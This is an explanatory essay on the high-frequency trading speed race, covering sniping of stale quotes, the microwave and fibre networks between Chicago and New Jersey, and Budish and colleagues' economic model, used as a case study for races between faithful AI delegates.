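# The high-frequency trading speed race as a model of races between AI delegates

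## How an electronic exchange rewards whoever is first

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which profit depends on reacting within milliseconds or less. Firms use algorithms to buy and sell shares, funds, currencies and futures on electronic exchanges, and for two decades they have spent heavily to react to public news slightly sooner than their rivals. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim traced this spending to the way exchanges handle orders. The trading firms' race also bears on whether rival people, firms or states would race if each had an obedient AI system to act for them, and what would be lost if they did.

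An AI delegate is an AI system that acts for one person, firm or state (its principal) and faithfully pursues its principal's aims. This definition assumes that the problem most AI safety research addresses, getting a system to do what its principal wants, has been solved. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, argues that solving this problem is not enough, because capable agents that each serve their own principal well can still produce disastrous results together.

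*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a small example. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 points, and a coast road, worth 2. Congestion takes 3 points from each car if both choose the motorway, and 2 from each if both choose the coast road. Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does (6 points against 0 if the other takes the coast road, 3 against 2 if it takes the motorway), so both cars take it and the passengers get 3 points each. If the cars had split up, the passengers would have had 8 points between them instead of 6, though the one on the coast road would have wanted compensation. The loss in this example is modest, but Sourbut and colleagues also prove that it can be arbitrarily large, even when both agents are perfectly obedient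 and competent and the game has only one stable outcome.

That theorem is about possible games, but high-frequency trading is an actual game with money at stake. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, already treat it as a precedent for AI assistants that bargain for their users. They think it plausible that such assistants would come under pressure to bargain faster and faster, which they call "high-frequency negotiation".

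### The order book and the spread

For each share, a typical exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The exchange matches these offers by best price and then by time of arrival. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The War Among Algorithms*, gives the example of a US share with bids to buy at $31.50, $31.49 and $31.48, and offers to sell at $31.51, $31.52 and upwards. An investor who wants to buy at once pays $31.51, and one who wants to sell at once gets $31.50. The one-cent difference is the bid-ask spread, which investors pay to trade without waiting.

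A trader who posts those bids and offers is called a liquidity provider. On modern exchanges this is usually a market-making algorithm that bids and offers continuously. When things go well, it might buy a hundred shares at $31.50 and sell them at $31.51, earning a dollar. Because the profit on each trade is so small, a firm needs enormous volume, and the largest market-makers trade hundreds of millions or even billions of shares a day.

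The provider earns its cent by taking a risk. Its quotes stay in the book for anyone to accept, so if the share's value changes, it has to withdraw them before someone else notices. MacKenzie describes a second kind of algorithm that waits for such moments. These algorithms, which traders call "taking" or "aggressive", post few quotes themselves and accept other firms' quotes when they calculate that they can profit. The division is loose, since a fast market-maker will also trade against a slower one's outdated quotes.

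Speed matters to market-makers even when no news arrives. The exchange fills bids at the same price in order of arrival, so a new bid at $31.50 joins the queue behind earlier bids at that price. A bid at the back trades less often and runs a higher risk of trading only when the price is about to fall.

### One price jump, step by step

A millisecond is a thousandth of a second, a microsecond a millionth and a nanosecond a billionth. A blink takes at least 100 milliseconds, or 100,000 microseconds. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (MacKenzie 2019, *Just how fast?*). By 2018 the fastest trading systems took 84 nanoseconds to receive a signal and send an order in response, and light travels about 25 metres in that time.

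The standard example of a race involves share-index futures and exchange-traded funds that track the same index. A share-index future is a contract to trade the value of an index, such as the S&P 500, on a later date at a price the parties agree today. The main American futures trade in a data centre in the Chicago suburbs, and the funds trade in data centres in New Jersey. An S&P 500 future and an S&P 500 fund are both claims on the same 500 companies, and their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, recounts how Budish and colleagues found that this correlation breaks down completely over a millisecond. One price has to move first, and it is usually the future's.

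Suppose that a fund share stands at $31.50 bid and $31.51 offered when a burst of buying in Chicago lifts the future by enough to make the fund share worth $31.55. The news takes a few milliseconds to reach New Jersey. Once it is there, every offer to sell at $31.51 is a stale quote: a standing offer whose price no longer reflects public information. (The bids are safe, since nobody will sell for $31.50 what is worth $31.55. Had the future fallen, the bids would have been the stale ones.)

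The firm that posted one of these offers, for a hundred shares, sends a message to cancel it. Its rivals have seen the same futures price at the same moment, and they send orders to buy at $31.51. Trying to buy before the offer is cancelled is called sniping, or latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and the arrival of a trader's response at the exchange. Immediate-or-cancel orders suit sniping because they either trade on arrival or lapse, so a sniper who is too late is not left with an unwanted order in the book.

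*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes in detail how an exchange's systems then handle the messages. Messages enter through gateways, computers working in parallel that check each message and translate it for the system behind them. A sequencer puts all the messages about one share into a single queue. The matching engine, which holds the order book, takes messages from the front of that queue one at a time, which is called serial processing. If a million messages about one share arrived at the same instant, the engine would still process them one by one, and one of them would be first.

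If the cancellation comes first, the offer is withdrawn and the snipers' orders lapse. If a sniper's order comes first, the trade goes through at $31.51, the owner gets a notice that it was too late to cancel, and the remaining snipers get nothing. The winning sniper holds a hundred shares worth four cents more each than it paid. The owner loses four dollars, as much as it earns from four successful rounds of buying and selling.

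The owner of an outdated quote will probably lose the race to cancel it, because the owner sends one cancellation while every rival sends an order to buy. If five equally fast firms compete, including the owner, the owner's message arrives first one time in five. It loses the other four times even if it has made no mistake. Liquidity providers recover these losses by quoting a wider spread, which raises costs for investors outside the race. In Budish and colleagues' formal model of this mechanism, firms invest in speed both to snipe and to avoid being sniped.

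In the London Stock Exchange data that Aquilina and colleagues analysed, the winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, at most a ten-thousandth of the time a blink takes. At this scale, luck plays some part because the exchange's gateways vary slightly in how long they take to handle a message. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one.

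A single jump in the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago sets off many races at once, in other index funds, foreign index futures and anything else whose price follows the S&P 500. Races can also start in individual shares. The same American share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and a large enough price change on any of them makes quotes on the rest stale. Each race is worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues put the total profit available from sniping, whoever wins it, at about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets.

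### Public news and private knowledge

Economists had an explanation for the bid-ask spread long before traders competed over microseconds. In the classic models of 1985, which Aldridge (2026) summarises in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a dealer knows that some customers are better informed than it is. One may have learned from months of research, for example, that a company is in trouble. The dealer cannot tell the informed customers from the others, so it charges everyone a spread wide enough to cover what it will lose to the informed ones.

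That is private information. The jump in the futures price is public among these firms, since many of them see it at almost the same time and all of them understand it. (Household investors are excluded because the fastest data feeds are expensive.) The owner of the stale quote knows exactly as much as the snipers do. Firms can still profit from this shared information because the exchange processes messages one at a time, so a sniper's order can arrive before the owner's update to the quote. Even if every firm received the news at the same instant and responded with the same equipment, one message would still be first, and the exchange would give that firm the trade.

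The two kinds of information also differ in how much they benefit everyone else. A trader who uncovers a company's troubles and sells its shares moves the price closer to the company's true value, perhaps weeks earlier than would otherwise have happened. A firm that wins a race moves the price to where the runner-up would have moved it microseconds later. Defenders of HFT can point to evidence, cited by Aldridge, that high-frequency traders on the whole push prices in the right direction and trade against temporary pricing errors. That is a good reason to want algorithms watching the market, but a much weaker reason to want one of them to be five microseconds ahead of another, which is what firms in the race are spending money to achieve.

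### Why trading is a useful case

Trading algorithms are about as faithful as delegates get. MacKenzie notes that a market-making algorithm that has just been picked off closes its losing position at the worse price, if necessary by buying back from the algorithm that picked it off, whereas human traders are tempted to hold on in the hope of a recovery. Faults do occur, but the race would continue even if every program did exactly what its firm intended. This makes it a cleaner test of obedient delegation than most real conflicts, where disloyal or incompetent agents also affect the outcome.

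Aquilina and colleagues counted an average of 537 races a day in each of the hundred largest London shares, or roughly one a minute. These races are also recorded in far more detail than arms races between states. Ordinary market data show only the winners, because an order that fails leaves the book unchanged. But Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked at the British financial regulator, obtained the full message traffic for 43 trading days in 2015. Its 2.2 billion messages include every failed attempt to snipe or cancel, with times from a single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's system.

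The comparison has limits. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, trading algorithms are far simpler than the AI agents they have in mind. A chip that reacts to a price in 84 nanoseconds cannot propose a truce. The flash crash of May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, raises a different problem. Tomašev and colleagues say algorithms triggered it, while Aldridge says high-frequency traders only amplified it. In either case the crash was a market breakdown, whereas the race has costs even when markets work normally.

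### Automation is not the race

Replacing people with machines made trading cheaper. Human market-makers charged a lot, and MacKenzie observes that a few of them often dominated a market and kept prices high. A cluster of computers costs less than a room of traders. It can also change its quotes quickly when conditions shift, which lowers its risk and lets it offer better prices.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld isolated part of this effect. Until 2003, specialists on the New York Stock Exchange updated the best bid and offer by hand. The exchange then switched to automatic updates, one group of shares at a time, and the quicker feedback helped algorithmic traders. Because the exchange chose when each share switched, the economists could separate the effect of algorithmic trading from its causes. Spreads narrowed, especially in the shares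 of large companies, and liquidity providers lost less to better-informed traders.

So speed has done investors some good, but it is hard to say which gains in speed helped. A provider that can revise a quote in milliseconds instead of seconds faces less risk and can charge less, even if all its rivals are equally fast. A lead of a few microseconds is valuable only because rivals are slower. The timing fits this distinction but does not prove it. According to the studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms still commonly measured their race in milliseconds around 2011, and in microseconds and nanoseconds ten years later.

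## Cables, microwave towers, lasers and co-location: what firms built to be faster

The public record of what firms did to get ahead is fullest for the route from Chicago to New Jersey, which carries futures prices to the share markets. Until 2010 those prices travelled through ordinary telecommunications fibre. That August, Spread Networks opened a new fibre-optic cable with a shorter path and faster equipment. It cost an estimated $300 million to build and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, according to figures cited by Budish and colleagues.

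In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) found that traders reacted faster as the new links opened. For 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they identified each millisecond when the price of the S&P 500 future changed in Chicago, and averaged the changes in the order book of an S&P 500 fund in New Jersey over the next 30 milliseconds. At first, the order book began to change after 7 or 8 milliseconds. This delay fell by 1 to 1.5 milliseconds around the time Spread's cable opened, and by August 2012 it was 3 or 4 milliseconds. On one ordinary day in February 2012, traders responded to a rise in the future's price by removing about 400 shares from the fund's offers and adding about 400 to its bids in the seventh millisecond alone.

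### How much time there was to save

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in air and about 200 in glass. The Chicago futures exchange keeps its matching engine in Aurora, Illinois, 1,179 kilometres from Nasdaq's in Carteret, New Jersey. A perfectly straight glass cable between the two would take 1,179 ÷ 200 = 5.9 milliseconds each way, or 11.8 for the round trip. Spread's cable took about 13, so a better cable could have saved little more than a millisecond. Through air, the same distance takes 1,179 ÷ 300 = 3.93 milliseconds each way, or 7.9 for the round trip. A radio signal could therefore make the round trip almost four milliseconds faster than a perfectly straight glass cable, which is more than Spread had gained over the older cables.

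AT&T had already linked New York and Chicago by microwave radio in 1949, with a chain of 34 hops. Each dish needs a clear line of sight to the next, so the curve of the Earth limits a hop to about 70 kilometres, and even a well-planned route between the two cities needs 20 or more hops. The difficulty in 2010 was the delay inside the radios. Over a 60-kilometre hop, a signal travels only about 100 microseconds faster through air than through glass fibre, and nearly every radio on the market added tens or even thousands of microseconds, because manufacturers had designed them for reliability and capacity. Within two years, by Laughlin and colleagues' estimate, at least thirteen manufacturers had developed faster equipment for traders, and some advertised delays below 10 microseconds.

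The first microwave route had its licences by autumn 2010, only months after Spread's cable opened. According to Budish and colleagues, microwave links cut the round trip to about 10 milliseconds and, by early 2015, to 8.1. Dice's *Microwaves Could Solve Need for Long-Haul, Low-Latency Networks* reported that one operator, McKay Brothers, had announced a round trip of 8.27 milliseconds between Aurora and Secaucus, New Jersey.

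*A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) follows the competition to April 2020. US operators must file the tower locations for each licensed link with the Federal Communications Commission. The researchers used these filings to reconstruct each network and calculate how long a signal would take to cross it. A signal needs at least 3.955 milliseconds to travel the 1,186 kilometres from Aurora to Secaucus. The fastest network took 4.00 milliseconds in 2013 and 3.962 in 2020.

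| Date | Fastest link | One-way time | Excess over light in a straight line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2010 | Older fibre | 7.25–7.95 ms | 3.3–4.0 ms | Laughlin and colleagues |
| August 2010 | Spread Networks' fibre | 6.65 ms | 2.7 ms | Laughlin and colleagues |
| 2012 | Microwave (range across 15 networks) | 4.2–5.2 ms | 0.3–1.3 ms | Laughlin and colleagues |
| Early 2015 | Microwave | 4.05 ms | 0.1 ms | Budish and colleagues (half the round trip) |
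| April 2020 | Microwave (New Line Networks) | 3.962 ms | 0.007 ms | Bhattacherjee and colleagues |

These links end at slightly different buildings, and the 2020 figure leaves out the small delay that each radio adds. Even so, the gains shrank quickly. Fibre and then microwave saved whole milliseconds in the first few years, but the best route improved by only 38 microseconds between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, New Line Networks' path was 7 microseconds slower than the minimum set by the speed of light. It led its nearest rival by about 0.4 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 115 metres, on a route of almost 1,200 kilometres.

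From late 2011, Laughlin and colleagues saw share prices in New Jersey appear to respond to futures price changes in Chicago in less than 3.93 milliseconds, the minimum time light would need to travel between the two markets. They suggest two explanations, neither of which requires a signal faster than light. Algorithms may have learned to predict the next futures price move from the state of the futures order book, or firms may have timed orders to reach both markets together.

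### Who built the towers, and who gave up

Laughlin and colleagues reconstructed 15 complete microwave routes for which companies had sought licences by September 2012. One route used 20 hops and ran only 9 kilometres longer than the shortest possible path, while another used 81 hops and ran 122 kilometres longer. Each extra hop adds delay and expense, so the fastest networks were also among the cheapest to build, at roughly $4.5 million against $20 million for the slowest. Speed depended mostly on skill in choosing towers. The whole effort was expensive because some fifteen chains of towers carried the same few prices over the same ground.

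Most of the builders did not last. MacKenzie counts 17 microwave links built on the route from 2010 onwards and says that only three firms were still competing by early 2019. A year later, Bhattacherjee and colleagues found nine connected networks between Aurora and Secaucus. This does not necessarily contradict MacKenzie's count, because only five of the nine were within 10 microseconds of the leader and one operator can file under several company names. Owners often conceal their ownership this way for commercial reasons. New Line Networks, for example, is a joint venture of two trading firms, Jump Trading and Virtu Financial, while McKay Brothers is independent and sells capacity to several firms. Another competitor, National Tower Company, cancelled 71 licences in 2017 and 2018 and disappeared.

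Microwave also has drawbacks that keep fibre in use. Rain and changes in the air can interrupt the signal. McKay Brothers claimed 99% availability during trading hours, which still means about four minutes of outage in a normal American trading day. The 15 routes of 2012 had a combined capacity of about 3.4 gigabits per second, a tiny fraction of what fibre carries, although reporting a change in a futures price takes only a few bits.

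Reliability may explain how a slightly slower network can stay in business. In 2020, Webline Holdings' network was 10 microseconds slower than New Line's on the route to Secaucus. But for 85% of Webline's links, losing that one link would still have left a route within 5% of the light-speed minimum, compared with 54% for New Line. Bhattacherjee and colleagues speculate that such a network wins when storms disrupt its rivals, even though it loses in fair weather.

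### The last few hundred metres

Once the long route was nearly straight, firms tried to shorten the last stretch to the data centres. The Chicago exchange did not let the microwave companies put dishes on its roof, so they used towers several hundred metres away and ran glass fibre from there. A signal takes a microsecond to cover 200 metres of fibre. In 2017, as MacKenzie recounts, Bloomberg revealed that an affiliate of Jump Trading had paid $14 million for a field across the road from the data centre. The field held a diesel generator and a short pole with two small antennae. The antennae cut the fibre run to tens of metres and saved up to a microsecond. The other two competitors then built their own antennae nearby.

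The data centre's owner later put up a tower just over 100 metres tall inside the grounds, at least 30 metres closer than any of these antennae. This made the field much less valuable to racers. MacKenzie expected all the competitors to rent space on the tower, because any firm that didn't would be at a disadvantage to rivals that did. The owner had also promised to use the same length of cable for every dish on the tower, so renting space would bring a firm level with its competitors but not ahead.

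Over short distances, firms can also use lasers or millimetre-wave radio, which works at higher frequencies than microwave. The New Jersey exchanges are up to about 50 kilometres apart, close enough to connect with a few relays. Both technologies send signals through air at almost the speed of light and can carry more data than a microwave link. Fog weakens lasers and heavy rain weakens millimetre waves, so firms can use each as a backup for the other.

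Hollow-core fibre is unaffected by weather. Light travels through it at nearly its speed in air, because it passes along an empty channel instead of through solid glass. It would cover 300 metres in 1 microsecond instead of 1.5. Laughlin and colleagues named hollow-core fibre in 2013 as a possible next step for the route.

### Crossing the sea

Firms could save much more time on routes across oceans. Between New York and London, a signal sent through air would arrive about 10 milliseconds before one sent through a 6,000-kilometre glass cable. But no one can build a line of towers across the Atlantic, so for years the competition was between submarine cables. Laughlin and colleagues list a Hibernia project, costing about $300 million, to cut the New York–London time by about 6 milliseconds. A cable between Singapore and Tokyo reportedly cost $430 million and saved 3 milliseconds.

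On the straightest line from London to Frankfurt, the English Channel is too wide for microwave links to cross using ordinary towers. In 2016 two microwave companies owned by trading firms asked to build masts 300 metres high, about the height of the Eiffel Tower, on the Kent coast. The local council refused in 2017, so the links had to cross further south, which MacKenzie says made them around ten microseconds slower.

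Shortwave radio can reach beyond the horizon because the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer high in the atmosphere, reflects part of the signal back to Earth. New shortwave antennas appeared in the Chicago suburbs in the late 2010s, and MacKenzie concludes they were almost certainly tests for trading across oceans. Shortwave carries little data and fails unpredictably with solar flares and the time of day. These limits may be tolerable if the message is only that a price has gone up or down.

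The distances to Asia are probably too great for direct shortwave. A single geostationary satellite would be slower than a cable, because it orbits more than 30,000 kilometres up, but a hundred or more satellites in low orbit, passing signals between them, could be faster. MacKenzie found two experienced network builders who thought this technically feasible and possibly affordable for trading firms, though in 2019 it was still a proposal.

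### Inside the data centre

Co-location means renting space for a firm's computers in the exchange's own data centre. The Chicago exchange moved its matching engine to Aurora in 2010, but for a time it still housed its customers' computers at the old site in the city, about 60 kilometres away. A price change could travel from Aurora to a customer's computer in Chicago and back to a microwave tower at Aurora before it started towards New Jersey. When the exchange opened co-location at Aurora in January 2012, firms could skip this detour and save up to half a millisecond. Laughlin and colleagues saw a possible drop in response times that month.

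Within a building, the differences shrink to nanoseconds but still matter. A signal takes 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre, so a customer whose cable was 20 metres longer than a rival's would start 100 nanoseconds behind, which is longer than the 84 nanoseconds the fastest systems take to respond. Exchanges therefore commonly give co-located customers cables of equal length and coil up the surplus for computers nearer the matching engine.

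Exchanges usually charge separate monthly fees for space, power, network connections and data feeds, and this income gives them a stake in the race. American share exchanges have to publish their fees, but a firm's total bill is private because it depends on how much the firm buys from each exchange. Individual prices that aren't on the exchanges' lists can also be hard to learn. MacKenzie, for example, could not find out what the microwave firms would pay for a place on the Chicago tower.

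Exchanges tell the two parties to a trade that it has happened before they report it on the public feed, so even a fast data feed does not always deliver the earliest news. Laughlin and colleagues point out that a firm could use its own trade in Chicago as a signal and send it to New Jersey ahead of everyone waiting for the feed.

By MacKenzie's account, the fastest response in 2011 took five microseconds, about sixty times as long as in 2018. Firms achieved this gain by building their trading logic into chips. An ordinary processor copies a message into memory and works through a program one instruction after another. A field-programmable gate array is a chip whose circuits a firm can arrange for a single task. Data flow straight through those circuits, which can begin work on a message before all of it has arrived. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026), software tested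 on the Chicago exchange's live feed typically needed about a microsecond just to update its copy of the order book, long enough for the fastest system of 2018 to receive a signal and send an order about a dozen times. Systems this fast have to be simple, since only a fairly short calculation fits into so little time.

### Which costs are on record

Few of the sums in this history come from published financial accounts. Spread's $300 million is an estimate from press reports, and it excludes running costs and the equipment customers needed to send light through the fibres they leased. The figures for the Singapore–Tokyo and Atlantic cables also come from the press. The $14 million price of Jump's field is more reliable, since it was a single purchase that journalists investigated.

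Licence filings show which microwave links companies planned to build, but Laughlin and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. They counted 554 hops and assumed $250,000 for each, near the top of the usual commercial range because traders wanted custom equipment, for a total of about $139 million. To estimate running costs, they took an engineer's rule of thumb for renting tower space and roughly doubled it to cover power and maintenance, which added about $100 million over five years. Together with Spread's cable, the total for this one route exceeds $500 million. The estimate could be too high, because some licensed links may never have operated, or too low, because it excludes early-stage networks and everything firms spent on chips, programmers and co-location.

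No comparable count exists for those other costs, and figures for the whole industry are mostly guesses. Laughlin and colleagues quote estimates of high-frequency traders' 2009 revenue that range from $7.2 billion to $25 billion. Estimates of what firms spent on speed deserve at least as much caution as these revenue figures.

### Predictable timing and computing power

On the Chicago–New Jersey route, a better choice of towers can have saved at most 7 microseconds between April 2020 and 2026, because the path was already that close to the shortest physically possible. Firms can still try to reduce delays in the radios. New Line's path has about 25 towers, so saving a microsecond at each would save more time than removing all the remaining excess distance.

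Firms also compete on how reliably they respond. Maciejewski studied more than a year of data for one of the Chicago exchange's main futures. Trades and quote changes arrive in bursts, and the matching engine often processes several within a microsecond. The exchange then publishes these updates in packets at least 7.5 microseconds apart. A trading system that always processes a packet within that time never builds up a queue, but a slower one falls further behind with each packet in a burst. If a system needs 16 microseconds per packet, the slowest 1% of its responses take about twice that long, and if it needs 32, they take four to five times the 32 microseconds. A firm can therefore have a good typical speed and still be late when the market is busiest. Maciejewski publishes trading software and has an interest in the subject, but these results come from measurements of the exchange's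 feed and simulations based on them.

The industry calls this predictability "determinism". In a December 2026 press release, Exegy urges firms to spend more on it, though as a supplier of trading technology it has a commercial interest in saying so (Traders Magazine, *Exegy 2027 Outlook*, 2026). Industry executives have similarly advised exchanges to judge their technology by its resilience as well as its speed, as volumes grow and markets move towards trading around the clock (Jakubowski, *Exchanges warned against relying on headline latency figures*, 2026).

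The evidence on computing power is weaker. Exegy's chief executive says access to it now limits trading firms' growth. Malakian (2026), in *Photonics*, argues that computers that process information with light could one day give these firms more control over their AI plans. These sources suggest that firms want more computing power, but they don't establish that it now decides who wins races measured in microseconds.

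### Paying to read the president's posts first

The newest fast feed sold to traders carries social media posts instead of prices. President Trump's posts on his social network, Truth Social, often move markets. In July, the South China Morning Post's *Trump Media pitched US$100,000 fee for fastest feed of US president’s posts* (2026) reported that the network's owner was offering traders quicker access. The service, called Truth API, went live on 1 August and covers the network's ten most-followed accounts. Ehsan (2026), in *Wall Street Is Paying Trump’s Company to See His Posts First*, gives a price of up to $100,000 a month, or $60,000 on a three-year plan. Company officials say subscribers get posts 50 milliseconds before someone checking the app.

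In August the chief executive told investors that the service had "more than 10" customers, mostly high-frequency traders, according to CBS News' *Trump Media has struggled to grow*. Ten customers at the reported prices would bring in between $7.2 million and $12 million a year. In October Reuters named the data company Bloomberg and the trading firms Susquehanna and Jump as customers. All three declined to comment, and Trump Media called the report misleading. Two senators have asked the securities regulator to investigate the service, and two press organisations have sued over it.

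Fifty milliseconds is an enormous lead in this race, more than twelve times as long as a price takes to get from Chicago to New Jersey, but it is a lead only over people who do not subscribe. If all subscribers receive a post together, paying the fee only keeps a firm level with its rivals, as a place on the Chicago tower does. According to a July headline from Ehsan's outlet, 24/7 Wall St., high-frequency traders said they had "no choice but to pay". Subscribers must still race one another to interpret the post and get an order to the exchange.

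## Economic theory: why every firm pays for speed and the prize stays the same

A trading firm that rents a place on the Chicago tower, or subscribes to the president's posts, gains no lead over rivals that do the same. The 2015 model by Budish and colleagues explains why firms pay anyway. In the model, the money ultimately comes from investors, and the total at stake does not depend on how fast the firms become or how much they spend.

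### A market where nobody has private information

The model has one stock, N trading firms and a stream of investors. A public signal, such as a futures price, gives the stock's true value at every moment. The signal jumps up or down at random moments and stays constant in between. Investors also arrive at random. Each wants to buy or sell one share immediately, and none knows anything the firms do not. The firms can always exchange a share for its true value at no cost, so they are never stuck with one. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit.

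In the lecture slides *Viewpoint*, Budish (2023) calls this a "best case" for liquidity. In the classic models, there is a spread because some investors are better informed than the firms. Here no investor is, so competing firms should undercut one another until the spread vanishes. If a share is worth 100p and one firm offers it at 101p, a rival could offer it at 100.5p and still make money from every investor who buys.

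Sniping prevents this. Suppose one firm, the liquidity provider, posts a bid and an offer for one share each, at a distance h below and above the true value. This distance, the half-spread, is what an investor pays for each trade. The other N − 1 firms post nothing and wait. When the signal jumps by more than h, all N firms race for the stale quote with equal chances of being first. The provider therefore cancels in time with probability 1/N and is sniped with probability (N − 1)/N, or nine times in ten if there are ten firms.

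### The spread condition

Let I be the number of investors who arrive in an hour, J the number of jumps in an hour, and G the expected sniping profit per jump. If every jump is 10p and the half-spread is 1p, then G is 9p. If jumps vary in size, G is the probability that a jump exceeds h, multiplied by the average amount by which those larger jumps exceed it. (A jump smaller than h does the provider no harm, because a sniper would pay more in half-spread than it gained.)

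On average, the provider earns this much an hour, before paying for its equipment:

I × h − J × G × (N − 1)/N

Each sniper earns:

J × G × 1/N

Any firm can take either role. If providing paid better than sniping, some of the snipers would post slightly cheaper quotes of their own, and h would fall. If sniping paid better, no firm would want to post quotes at that price, and h would rise. The half-spread therefore settles where the two amounts are equal, which gives the spread condition:

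I × h = J × G × (N − 1)/N + J × G × 1/N = J × G

The left-hand side is what investors pay in an hour. The right-hand side is the prize, the total profit available from sniping. N drops out because a firm that posts quotes bears a loss (N − 1)/N of the time and also gives up the 1/N chance of winning it would have had as a sniper, and these fractions add up to one. A provider with one rival is sniped less often than a provider with a hundred, but it gives up a much better chance of sniping, so it needs the same spread.

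### The entry condition

Now suppose that being fast costs each firm c an hour, for its share of cables, chips and programmers. Whichever role it takes, a firm earns J × G/N before that cost. As long as this is more than c, another firm can join the race and make money. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives the entry condition:

N × c = J × G = I × h

Budish sums this up as an equality between the prize, the firms' spending on speed and the cost to investors. The firms compete away their own profits by spending on equipment, so their competition doesn't narrow the spread for investors.

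### A worked example

Suppose that 90 investors arrive in an hour, that the price jumps ten times, and that each jump is 10p. The spread condition is then:

90 × h = 10 × (10 − h)

so 100 × h = 100, and the half-spread is 1p. Investors pay 90 × 1p = 90p an hour. Snipers can make 9p on each of ten jumps, which is also 90p.

With ten firms, the half-spread ends up at 1p because providing quotes and sniping then earn the same profit. The provider collects 90p from investors and loses 81p to snipers, keeping 9p, and a sniper who wins one race in ten also makes 9p. At a half-spread of 0.5p, the provider would collect 45p and lose 9.5p on each of nine quotes, leaving it 40.5p worse off, while each sniper made 9.5p, so no firm would choose to provide. At 2p, the provider would collect 180p, lose 72p and keep 108p, while each sniper made only 8p, so snipers would undercut it.

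If speed costs each firm 9p an hour, ten firms can just cover their costs. If the cost halves to 4.5p, 20 firms can. The provider then loses the race for its quotes 19 times in 20, but the half-spread is still 1p and the prize is still 90p. Total spending on speed also stays at 90p an hour, because twice as many firms each spend half as much.

The prize changes when the market itself changes. If jumps come twice as often, the spread condition becomes 90 × h = 20 × (10 − h). The half-spread rises to 1.82p and the prize to about 164p. The prize does not quite double, because the wider spread leaves the winner of each race 8.18p instead of 9p.

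| Change to the example | Half-spread | Prize per hour | Firms the prize supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (speed costs 9p) | 1p | 90p | 10 |
| Speed costs 4.5p | 1p | 90p | 20 |
| 20 jumps an hour instead of 10 | 1.82p | 164p | 18 |
| Jumps of 20p instead of 10p | 2p | 180p | 20 |
| 180 investors an hour instead of 90 | 0.53p | 95p | 10 |

When all jumps have the same size, S, the prize is I × J × S/(I + J). Neither the cost of speed nor the number of firms appears in this formula. In the last row of the table, twice as many investors share the cost of sniping, so each pays about half as much and the prize barely changes. Snipers therefore gain much more from volatile prices than from busy investors.

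Sniping also discourages firms from offering many shares at once. Suppose that only 30 of the 90 investors want a second share. If the provider offers one, it will earn the half-spread on that share 30 times an hour, but snipers will try to take it after all ten jumps, just as they do with the first. The condition for the second share is therefore 30 × h = 10 × (10 − h), which gives a half-spread of 2.5p. Investors with larger orders pay more per share, even though nobody in this market has private information.

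### What stays the same when everyone gets faster

Budish and colleagues argue that the race is wasteful by comparing one level of technology with a faster one. If every firm replaces fibre with microwave, each jump still leaves one stale quote behind, the exchange still gives it to whichever message arrives first, and the winner still makes 9p. The firms have paid for speed, but the prize and the spread are the same as before.

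Faster technology may still change which firms win, since the first to switch to microwave will take races from those still using fibre. It also makes prices reflect news slightly sooner. The move from fibre to microwave, for example, let the price of an index fund in New Jersey catch up with the futures price about 2.6 milliseconds earlier. The model assigns no value to these earlier price updates, and that assumption matters a good deal.

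The claim also holds the price jumps and the investors constant. Turbulent prices would enlarge the prize and calm prices would shrink it, even if no firm bought any equipment. So a rise or fall in sniping profits after an upgrade would not refute the model. A prize that shrank steadily as firms got faster, with volatility and trading volume held equal, would count against it. Budish and colleagues saw no such decline in their price data for 2005 to 2011.

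### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none made it. The trading race has this structure, as a version of the example with only two firms shows. Speed costs 9p an hour and a slow firm pays nothing.

If neither firm buys speed, they are equally fast and split the 90p prize, making 45p each. If both buy speed, they split the same prize but pay 9p each, which leaves each with 36p. If only one buys speed, it wins every race. If the slow firm posted quotes, it would lose to the fast firm after each of the ten jumps, so it would need a half-spread of 1p to break even. The fast firm can therefore post quotes just below 1p, cancel them safely after every jump and collect almost the whole 90p from investors. It keeps about 81p after paying for speed, and the slow firm gets nothing.

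| Hourly profit | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays slow** | Both make 45p | Firm makes nothing, rival makes 81p |
| **Firm buys speed** | Firm makes 81p, rival makes nothing | Both make 36p |

A firm that buys speed makes 81p instead of 45p if its rival stays slow, and 36p instead of nothing if its rival is fast. It gains 36p either way, so both firms buy speed, and each ends up 9p worse off than if neither had. With ten firms, each makes 9p if all stay slow and nothing if all are fast. The dilemma disappears only if speed costs more than a firm wins by having it, which with two firms means more than 45p.

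Investors pay 1p per trade in all four cells, or slightly less when only one firm is fast. Aldridge draws a similar table, in which both firms pay for speed and competition eliminates their gains. Competition does eliminate the firms' profits once enough of them have entered, but investors get none of that money back.

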